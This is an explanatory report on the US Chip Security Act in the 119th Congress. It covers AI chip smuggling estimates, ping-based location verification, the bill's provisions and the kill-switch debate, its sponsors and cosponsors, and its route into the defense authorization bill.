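# The Chip Security Act in the 119th Congress (2025–2026)

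## AI chip smuggling and the ways a bill can become law

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the United States Congress. It would make the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced artificial intelligence chips to secure them with a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a country where US law forbids it. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1705 in the Senate and H.R. 3447 in the House of Representatives. It had not become law by December 6, 2026. According to news reports from that week, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, whose final text was due within days.

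### Export controls on AI chips

The chips at issue are data center processors that AI developers use by the thousand to train and run their models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The Commerce Department has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later to cover slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original limits.

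US export controls often require a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, rather than banning exports outright. In January 2026, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for some advanced chips and began deciding case by case, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. Nvidia's H200 can now go to China on those terms, but its newer and faster Blackwell chips cannot, which leaves a strong reason to smuggle them.

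To find out which rules apply to a product, exporters use its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code on Commerce's list of controlled goods. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The bill uses these codes to define what it covers. The controls still apply once the goods are abroad, so a Malaysian firm that buys a controlled chip legally and resells it to China without a license breaks US law.

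### How the chips reach China

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build them into servers. Those companies sell the servers to cloud providers and AI labs, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers, so the original exporter may never deal with the final owner. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how smugglers exploit this. They buy through a shell company in a third country, usually in East or Southeast Asia, and then ship the goods to China, sometimes relabeled as tea or toys. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, and investigators can need years to expose it.

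One case in the paper, drawn from reporting by the news site The Information, involved about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips worth $120 million. A company in eastern China ordered them through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips left for China some weeks later.

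Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly. Juniewicz makes a broader comparison in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, though a mismatch in customs data cannot prove it.

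Chinese companies also rent restricted chips that stay in data centers outside China. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this is generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The smuggling estimates exclude these rentals.

### How many chips

The most commonly quoted estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024. Campaigners for the bill, such as the CAIS Action Fund, use this figure. It is the median of a simulation in the CNAS paper, not a count of known cases. Grunewald and Fist put the plausible range at 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

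Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo method, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates a total, producing a range of totals. The model has two channels. In the first, vendors in China sell chips that shell companies bought from resellers. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 such vendors in 2024, so they used a range of 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia serve as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the vendor channel mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

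The estimated total depends heavily on sales per vendor. The geometric midpoints of the two vendor ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor per year, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. But the authors' tally of press reports put average sales nearer 200 chips per vendor per year, which would make the total about 15,000. They chose the wider range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because bigger operations may have escaped notice. Their reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about dealers whom nobody has observed.

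There is a newer estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by a research group that tracks AI computing, has a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. The two studies are easier to compare in plain chips:

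| Period | Grunewald and Fist, median | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 140,000 | 169,000 |
| 2025 | no estimate | 280,000 |

The agreement on 2024 is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's vendor model for half of its estimate. The other half is new and scales up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, by assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion becomes public.

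About nine-tenths of that alleged total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The evidence in the Megaspeed case has since weakened. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, Grunewald reports, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of those chips reached China, so its range still stands. The evidence reasonably supports an estimate on the order of 100,000 or more smuggled chips a year, but not a more exact figure.

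### Why nobody knows where a chip is after delivery

A license application names a buyer and a destination, but it cannot show what the buyer will do with the chips. BIS relies largely on exporters to screen their customers, and the law gives them little reason to screen carefully. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so a company that knows less about its resellers' customers runs less legal risk.

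BIS can send its own officers to check, but it has few of them. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that he wanted to increase the number of export control officers overseas from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Six officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. The bureau's enforcement budget in 2024 was about $55 million, while Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. BIS asked for 40 more officers abroad and 290 more enforcement agents at home for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

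More inspectors would help, but an inspection shows only where a chip is on the day of the visit. The Malaysian broker had rented his data center space with this limit in mind.

Location verification means checking where an exported chip is, or at least that it is not in a forbidden country, as often as needed. The bill does not prescribe a technique, but most proponents favor a ping-based one, in which a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Mulligan (2025) gives two reasons for not using GPS: users can fake its signals, and the signals often fail to penetrate data center walls.

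Suppose a landmark server in Singapore pings a chip that its owner says is in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal had to go out and come back, so it traveled at most 5 milliseconds each way, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server:

distance ≤ (10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

Hainan, an island in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. Processing time and indirect cable routes only add delay, so the true distance is shorter than the calculated limit.

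*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out critics' objection that users could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays. In a ping check, a smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot appear to be next door to a server in Singapore. A 40-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometers. That range includes much of China, so the reply doesn't show whether the chip is there, but an owner who keeps producing such replies invites an investigation. To make the chip seem closer, a smuggler would need another device, nearer the server, to answer in its place. This would require the secret key that identifies the chip, which on Nvidia's products is part of the silicon and hard to extract, though perhaps not for a determined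 state.

Two other objections are stronger. Some data centers have no outside internet connection, and large cloud companies do not run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond is poor evidence that someone has diverted it. And a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every check. The cost seems modest compared with either problem. CSIS estimates it at under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, not including the exporters' own compliance work.

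### Passing alone

A bill can become law on its own. After a member introduces it, the chamber's leadership refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, which for export controls is the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. Most bills get no further. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. They often begin by adopting a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text.

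In the House, a bill with broad support can pass quickly under "suspension of the rules", which allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. For other bills, the House Rules Committee usually sets the terms of debate first, and the bill then needs a simple majority. In the Senate, a bill can pass in moments if no senator objects. If one does, supporters generally need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. They also need days of floor time, which Senate leaders seldom give to a narrow bill. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it.

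### Traveling inside the defense bill

Members try to attach their bills to the NDAA because floor time is scarce. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The NDAA also covers matters well beyond defense. For example, the fiscal 2026 act included language from a separate bill on survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

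The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own version of the annual defense bill. To offer a floor amendment, a House member files it with the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may consider and excludes many. Senators can add material in committee or on the floor, but in some years the Senate never votes on its own version, and the committee's text serves as its position in negotiations with the House. The fiscal 2027 bill was at about that stage in mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the full House's text with the Senate committee's.

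Negotiators then settle on one final text, usually late in the year. The chair and the senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee lead the talks. For fiscal 2027 these are Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. The negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber passed or include one that neither did. Each chamber then normally votes yes or no on the whole text, so a provision in it is very likely to become law, and there is almost no way to restore one that the negotiators left out.

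The Armed Services Committees have no authority over export controls, however. Before the negotiators accept a provision from another committee's field, they ask that committee's leaders to consent. They do this partly out of courtesy, since every chair wants the same protection, and partly because that committee knows the law the provision would change and an angry chair can make trouble for a bill that has to pass before the year ends. One chair's refusal can keep a provision out, so it was news on December 3, 2026, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip export bills to the NDAA. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, noted that he had not signaled support before, and according to Faisal his was the last approval the measures needed.

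Both routes close when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that the two chambers have not passed by then dies, whatever stage it has reached. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, under a new number, and start over with referral and markup.

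## What the bill required when introduced in May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 1705 on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the nearly identical H.R. 3447 a week later. The Senate text, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has four sections. The first three give the title, a statement of Congress's views, and definitions, and section 4 contains every duty and power.

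The statement of views has no legal force, but it shows what the sponsors were offering chip companies. If smuggling became easier to detect, the government could relax other export rules and let more countries receive larger shipments faster. Section 4 only requires Commerce to include any recommendations on relaxing those rules in its later reports to Congress.

### The products

The bill defines a "covered integrated circuit product" by its export control code. It lists 3A090 and 4A090, along with 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which cover chips and computers that are just as powerful but that Commerce lists elsewhere for other reasons. The definition also includes any successor or "substantially similar" code, so Commerce could not exempt a chip by renumbering its list. Commerce could still exempt a chip by raising the performance thresholds for these codes, because the bill sets none of its own.

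The introduced text sets no other limits on scope. It has no exception for chips sold for uses outside data centers or for exports to close allies, so a covered server bound for London would need the same kind of protection as one bound for Malaysia.

The bill defines "chip security mechanism" just as broadly. The mechanism can work through software, hardware or firmware (the low-level software built into a device), or be a physical security measure.

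### The duties due within 180 days

The main duty in Section 4(a) falls on the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days from enactment to require that covered products be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. The requirement would also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. Commerce's rule, rather than the bill itself, would bind exporters.

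The bill allowed Commerce to require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This partly answers critics of the deadline, who said, according to CSIS, that major chip design changes take two to three years. A technique that needs a new chip design would not be feasible on that date, but a software update might be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that companies could introduce location checks in as little as six months.

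The bill has no phase-in period, so if Commerce spent five months writing its rule, exporters would have one month to comply or stop shipping. They would also need access to a network of landmark servers near the world's main data centers.

The requirement would not apply to chips already abroad until someone reexported or transferred them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says in its article *The Chip Security Act* (2025) that a firmware update could in principle locate those chips too. The bill does not require such an update.

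By the same 180-day deadline, Commerce must also require reports from anyone who has received a license "or other authorization" to export a covered product. They must promptly tell the head of BIS if they obtain credible information that the product is somewhere other than the location in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered or tried to tamper with it, including by trying to fake the chip's location.

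The bill does not define "promptly" or "credible information", and it does not require license holders to look for evidence. But the reporting duty has no minimum threshold, so, read literally, it covers a server that has moved across town as well as one that has moved to China.

### The study of further mechanisms

Section 4(b) requires Commerce to assess, within a year of enactment, which "secondary" mechanisms, if any, covered products should have in addition to location verification. The aims are to improve compliance with export law, prevent or detect unauthorized use, identify smuggling intermediaries, and serve any other national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considers appropriate.

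Commerce must examine the feasibility, reliability and effectiveness of several techniques:

- ways to stop people from tampering with or disabling the chips
- "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing
- ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone has acquired illegally
- any other method that the Secretary thinks would prevent unauthorized use

For each technique, Commerce must weigh how much it would likely improve compliance and detection against its costs and drawbacks, including slower chips and new security vulnerabilities. Commerce must also judge how easily someone could defeat the technique and estimate what it would cost to do so at scale. The estimate matters because a method that works on one chip in a laboratory may be too expensive for a smuggler to repeat on thousands.

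Commerce must submit its report to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs Committees within the same year. The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. If it recommends any mechanisms, it must include a plan for introducing them.

If the Secretary decides that a mechanism is appropriate, Commerce must require it on exports within two years of completing the assessment, without another vote by Congress. That deadline could fall three years after enactment. Cotton's office explained in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) that the longer schedule allows for the years companies need to develop a new generation of chips. The bill's only instruction on how to carry out the requirements is that the Secretary must "prioritize confidentiality".

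### Powers, reports and the differences between the two bills

Under section 4(c), Commerce may check the ownership and location of exported products however it chooses. It may also keep a record of where each product is and who is using it, and may require license holders to supply that information. The section does not require Commerce to use any of these powers.

Section 4(d) requires further reports, the first within two years of enactment and then one a year for three years. Each must cover mechanisms that companies or researchers have developed in the past year and evaluate whether any should be added to the secondary requirements or replace them. Commerce would also use these reports to recommend looser export rules for chips with good enough protection.

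The introduced text contains no penalties, no funding for BIS, and no power to waive the requirements. Commerce would presumably have relied on the penalties in existing export control law. The text also lacks a "rule of construction", a clause that limits how agencies and courts can interpret a law. This omission matters for the dispute over kill switches.

The Senate bill differs from the House bill in three places, each time by adding coordination with the Secretary of Defense. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, contains the full House text.

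| Provision | Deadline | Difference between S. 1705 and H.R. 3447 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of views and definitions, sections 2 and 3 | None | None |
| Location verification, 4(a)(1) | 180 days after enactment | None |
| Reporting duty for license holders, 4(a)(2) | 180 days after enactment | None |
| Assessment of further mechanisms, 4(b)(1) | 1 year after enactment | Senate adds coordination with Defense |
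| Report on that assessment, 4(b)(2) | 1 year after enactment | Senate adds coordination with Defense |
| Requirement to use further mechanisms, 4(b)(3) | 2 years after the assessment | None |
| Location checks and records, 4(c) | None; optional | None |
| Recurring assessments and reports, 4(d) | 2 years after enactment, then yearly for 3 years | Senate adds coordination with Defense on the assessments |

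This difference affects only who takes part in the studies, though it could matter because the Pentagon might favor stricter mechanisms than Commerce would. Exporters would have the same duties under either bill, and neither gives the Pentagon a formal role in the 180-day rule or in the final decision to require a secondary mechanism.

### One server, from the United States to Malaysia

Suppose the bill had become law as introduced, Commerce had issued its rules, and an American company had built a server with Nvidia chips and sold it to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

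The server maker starts by applying for an export license, naming the data center and its address. If BIS allowed this shipment without a license, the server would still need location verification, because that requirement applies to the product. The reporting duty might not apply, because it covers only people who have received a license or other authorization.

The bill does not specify who must then equip the server with a mechanism. Nvidia would probably have to do the technical work, because a ping-based check depends on the company's firmware and on the secret keys in its chips. As the exporter, the server maker would have to make sure the mechanism was in place before the server left the country.

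The bill does not directly require the data center to answer location checks once the server reaches Johor. It also does not specify who runs the landmark servers, how often a chip must respond, or who sees the results. Commerce would have to settle these points in its rules, and the server maker would probably write the data center's obligations into the sales contract. If a landmark in Singapore received a reply after two milliseconds, the server would be within 200 kilometers of it, which is consistent with Johor. Commerce could run its own check and add the server to its record.

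A year later, the data center sells the server to another Malaysian company. This is an in-country transfer, which the export control statute defines as a change in the end use or end user within the same foreign country. The server must have its mechanism before the sale. If the American server maker obtains credible information about a new user not named in the application, it must tell BIS.

The new owner then ships the server to Shenzhen without a license. This reexport is illegal under existing law, and the location checks should start to fail because replies take too long or stop. But the company that notices may not be the one that has to report it. If Nvidia runs the checks and the server maker holds the license, the server maker must report, but only once it has the information, and the introduced text does not require Nvidia to pass it on. The committee version of March 2026 partly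 closed this gap. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for that version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), it would require unlicensed companies involved in producing, selling or transferring the chips to provide information when Commerce asked for it.

The server maker also has to decide whether a chip's failure to respond counts as credible information, since data centers turn chips off for ordinary reasons. If it does report, BIS can investigate the buyer and refuse future licenses, but the server in Shenzhen keeps working in the meantime.

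### Would the bill lead to kill switches?

A way to disable the server remotely would solve that last problem, and critics feared that the bill would lead to one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes government-mandated backdoors in encryption, objected to both the location feature and the remote shutoff that might follow it. American companies sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the feature could locate chips in sensitive military or government systems, or use the feature to break into those systems and disrupt them. Older chips could keep such flaws long after they were fixed in newer models.

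The group criticized section 4(b) more sharply. It saw the study of methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips as a path to a kill switch, a control that disables a chip remotely. It also noted that others had already proposed related controls. In January 2024, the research organization RAND had suggested chips that could do only a limited amount of computing before the owner had to renew a license.

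The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Nvidia compared such controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year, and only one commercial phone used it. In its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" but accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user". The post did not mention the bill.

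Nvidia had a commercial reason to worry even if the feature proved secure, because foreign customers may avoid a product they suspect has a hidden control, even if it has none. In July 2025, according to CSIS, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing claims by American experts that the chip could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

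Supporters replied that critics had misdescribed the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in July 2025 that the proposal did not call for GPS tracking, kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. In December, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* asserted that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The paper argued that ping-based software would use channels that Nvidia's customers already rely on to authenticate their chips. The software would reveal a chip's approximate region but could not read its data or change its performance.

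This reply is largely right about the location requirement in section 4(a). A chip can answer a ping without giving anyone the power to turn it off, and the Foundation for American Innovation described a small team that built a working prototype on Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks. The Clipper chip was far more intrusive because it gave the government access to the content of communications. Some risk remains, since any software that answers outside requests can have flaws, and a legal mandate would put such software on every covered chip that leaves the country.

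The mandate is also the main point of disagreement between Nvidia and the bill's supporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted Nvidia's remark about user-controlled software as if it supported the bill, but left out the word "optional", whereas the bill would make the feature compulsory. If the owner controls the software, a smuggler could switch it off, and the only sign of this would be that the chip had stopped reporting.

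The reply is wrong about section 4(b) as introduced. That section would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of stolen chips, which plainly include disabling them remotely, and to require any method the Secretary found appropriate. The introduced text did not rule out a kill switch, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy overstated its case by writing that manufacturers would "in effect" install one, because the Secretary could reject the idea and had to consider new vulnerabilities first.

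Section 4(b) requires a study of workload verification, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also wrote that the bill verifies where chips are, "not what they compute". Section 4(c) lets Commerce keep a record of every covered product's location and user, despite the group's statement that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report.

As introduced, S. 1705 and H.R. 3447 lacked the clause against kill switches that supporters quote. It appears in the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a draft substitute dated July 15, 2025. That draft also dropped workload verification and changes to functionality from the list of methods to study, and it named on-site audits as an acceptable mechanism. Supporters often cite audits as the answer for data centers with no internet connection, but the introduced text required chips to be "outfitted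 with" a mechanism, and it is doubtful that an inspector's visit could count as one.

The wording that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted in December matches a later draft, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Huizenga prepared for the defense bill in August. At the time, the versions that members had introduced as bills lacked the clause. The committee's March 2026 version included a rule of construction to protect chips' functionality, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Huizenga's June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026) kept the language on kill switches and geofencing.

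Even those later versions do not expressly forbid Commerce from imposing a kill switch, whether under the measure's broad language on further mechanisms or under the department's existing export control powers. The August wording provides only that nothing in the measure "may be construed as requiring" Commerce to demand a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

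## Sponsors, cosponsors and committee referrals

Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill alone on May 8, 2025, according to the official text, U.S. Congress' *S. 1705* (2025). Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, became his first cosponsor 12 days later.

The House bill's eight original sponsors were evenly split between the parties. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on May 15 with seven cosponsors, according to U.S. Congress. Three were Republicans (John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood) and four were Democrats (Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer).

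In the official record, Huizenga is the sponsor and the other members who introduced the bill are cosponsors. A press release from the House Select Committee on China lists its own chairman, Moolenaar, first among those members, which can make him look like the sponsor. FDD Action calls Foster the "co-lead", an informal title for a sponsor's main partner, often from the other party.

### What the original House sponsors brought

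Huizenga had the most useful position. He chairs the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia, which, despite its name, oversees BIS, the agency that would have to carry out the bill. He also sits on the full committee, which would decide whether the bill advanced. Four weeks after introducing it, he chaired a hearing on the bureau's budget (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, 2025), where Kessler asked for more export control officers overseas.

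Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were the chairman and senior Democrat of the Select Committee on China, which the House created to investigate competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The select committee can hold hearings, publish findings and recommend laws, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor, so its leaders needed Foreign Affairs to act on smuggling. Crawford chaired the House Intelligence Committee, which gave him access to classified information about China, but his committee has no authority over Commerce's export rules.

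Foster's contribution was technical. In the sponsors' launch statement, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, he described himself as "Congress' chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist". In early May 2025, before either bill appeared, he said that he was preparing legislation to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. H.R. 3447 made only the tracking mandatory and left changes to a chip's functionality to Commerce's study. Some critics expected that study to lead to a kill switch, and Foster, one of the bill's main backers, had wanted something close to one.

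Foster also discussed the bill with Nvidia. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. He said that when he raised the tracking measures in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had written in March that the same measures were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

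Foster supports the bill, and his account is secondhand. He has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm the account. It is still plausible, because a small team had already built a working prototype on Nvidia's H100, and a company can oppose a law requiring a feature that it believes it could build.

The other three had worked on related subjects. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, had co-chaired a House task force on AI in the previous Congress. LaHood and Gottheimer had introduced a bill in February 2025 to ban the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app from government devices.

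### How the lists grew

Members cosponsor a bill to show public support for it. They can do so at any time while the bill is in committee, and cosponsoring does not oblige them to vote for it. In the Senate, the sponsor usually asks for a cosponsor to be added. For example, Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland became a cosponsor of S. 1705 "at the request of Mr. Cotton", according to Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of the Senate's proceedings for May 21, 2026.

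The table gives running totals based on the dates in the congressional records. It leaves out the two sponsors, Huizenga and Cotton.

| Date | H.R. 3447 cosponsors | S. 1705 cosponsors |
|---|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | 7 (3 Republicans, 4 Democrats) | 0 |
| August 31, 2025 | 21 (11 Republicans, 10 Democrats) | 3 (1 Republican, 2 Democrats) |
| November 30, 2025 | 30 (17 Republicans, 13 Democrats) | 7 (4 Republicans, 3 Democrats) |
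| March 31, 2026 | 35 (21 Republicans, 14 Democrats) | 10 (6 Republicans, 4 Democrats) |
| June 30, 2026 | 36 (22 Republicans, 14 Democrats) | 21 (12 Republicans, 9 Democrats) |

The House bill gained cosponsors fastest in its first few months. Eight members joined in August 2025, the month Huizenga prepared his first amendment to the defense bill. The bill had 30 cosponsors, the figure given in the Select Committee's press release, from November 7 to December 16, 2025. After that date only Republicans joined, most recently Don Bacon of Nebraska on May 12, 2026. U.S. Congress still listed 36 cosponsors in September 2026.

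Foreign Affairs has 51 members, according to LegiList's *Foreign Affairs Committee*. Those who cosponsored the bill include the Democrat Brad Sherman and the Republicans Andy Barr, Keith Self and Mike Lawler. Self chairs the subcommittee on Europe and Lawler the one on the Middle East and North Africa, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, did not cosponsor the bill, but the committee approved it in March 2026, so a chairman's absence from the list of cosponsors is weak evidence that he opposes a bill.

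Only eight senators had cosponsored the bill by the end of 2025. Of the 21 cosponsors, 11 signed on between April 13 and June 23, 2026, after the House committee's vote, according to U.S. Congress records. Five of the last eight (Tommy Tuberville, Mark Kelly, Elissa Slotkin, Eric Schmitt and Rick Scott) sit on the Armed Services Committee. The timing suggests that senators had begun to see the bill as a candidate for inclusion in that year's defense bill, though they could have supported adding it without cosponsoring it. The total was still 21 in November.

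Members of both parties' leadership support the bill in the Senate. U.S. Senate's *Leadership & Officers* lists Cotton among the Republican leaders, and Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer among the Democratic ones. Warren, who is also the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the Banking Committee, became a cosponsor on February 12, 2026. Schumer, the Democratic leader, joined on June 15.

Cotton and Warren rarely agree on policy, and they emphasized different benefits. Cotton presented the bill as a way to "expand access to U.S. technology" without endangering national security, which fits its promise of looser export rules for well-protected chips. Warren emphasized enforcement, and in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*, she called the bill a "commonsense fix" that would help officials stay ahead of smugglers. A senator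 could want one result without the other, which helps explain how the bill attracted both senators. This difference could also lead to a later dispute over how far Commerce should relax the rules once location checks are in place.

Ten of the 24 members of the Banking Committee are cosponsors, going by the roster in POPVOX's *Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*:

- seven of its 13 Republicans: Cynthia Lummis, Jim Banks, Pete Ricketts, David McCormick, Kevin Cramer, John Kennedy and Thom Tillis
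- three of its 11 Democrats: Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Alsobrooks

The bill's cosponsors on the committee are three short of a majority, though other members could still vote for it. Cotton and Rick Scott of Florida, the last senator to cosponsor the bill, are not on the committee. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, is not a cosponsor.

### Why the bills went to Foreign Affairs and Banking

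House and Senate rules classify export controls differently. The House treats them as a tool of foreign policy and assigns them to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The Senate groups them with trade and finance and assigns them to the Banking Committee. Banking's Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance handles them, along with export promotion, the Export-Import Bank and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial production for national defense. BIS still appears in the subcommittee's list of responsibilities as the Bureau of Export Administration, its name until 2002.

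Congress refers bills to committees by subject, and neither the Senate Commerce Committee nor the House Energy and Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over export controls. The Chip Security Act therefore went to other committees, even though it instructs the Commerce Department.

The House referred H.R. 3447 only to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The House can refer a bill to several committees when it touches on several subjects, and each can then delay it. With a single referral, the sponsors had to persuade only one committee, and Huizenga already chaired one of its subcommittees. His subcommittee deals with both of the bill's concerns, controlling exports and promoting them. He noted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) that it oversees BIS and the International Trade Administration, the Commerce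 agency that helps American companies sell abroad.

The sponsors had no such advantage in the Senate. POPVOX lists Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, as chair of the subcommittee responsible for export controls and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, as its ranking member. Neither has cosponsored S. 1705, but five of the subcommittee's nine members have.

### A Senate committee that has not acted

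The Banking Committee does not appear to have marked up S. 1705. In November 2026, U.S. Congress still listed the bill as "Introduced", with no recorded votes. The House bill was listed as "In Committee" in September, after a committee had voted on it, so a Banking markup would probably have changed the Senate bill's status too. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, did not signal support for the bill until December 2026, as Political Wire noted.

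The bill advanced in the House because the chairman there put it to a vote, although a smaller share of members had backed it than in the Senate. By the end of June 2026, about 9 percent of House members had sponsored or cosponsored the bill, compared with 22 percent of senators.

The wording of S. 1705 has not changed since May 2025 because the bill has not had a markup. Senators who signed on in June 2026 formally endorsed the original bill, three months after the House committee rewrote the House version. The Senate text still lacks the later clause on kill switches. Cosponsors may well prefer the newer wording, but the cosponsor list does not record which version they support.

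The Banking Committee has not amended S. 1705 or issued a written report explaining its terms. Agencies and courts sometimes consult such reports when a law leaves important terms undefined, as this bill does. Senators with doubts about the bill have not had to vote on it, so it is hard to judge how much opposition it would face on the Senate floor.

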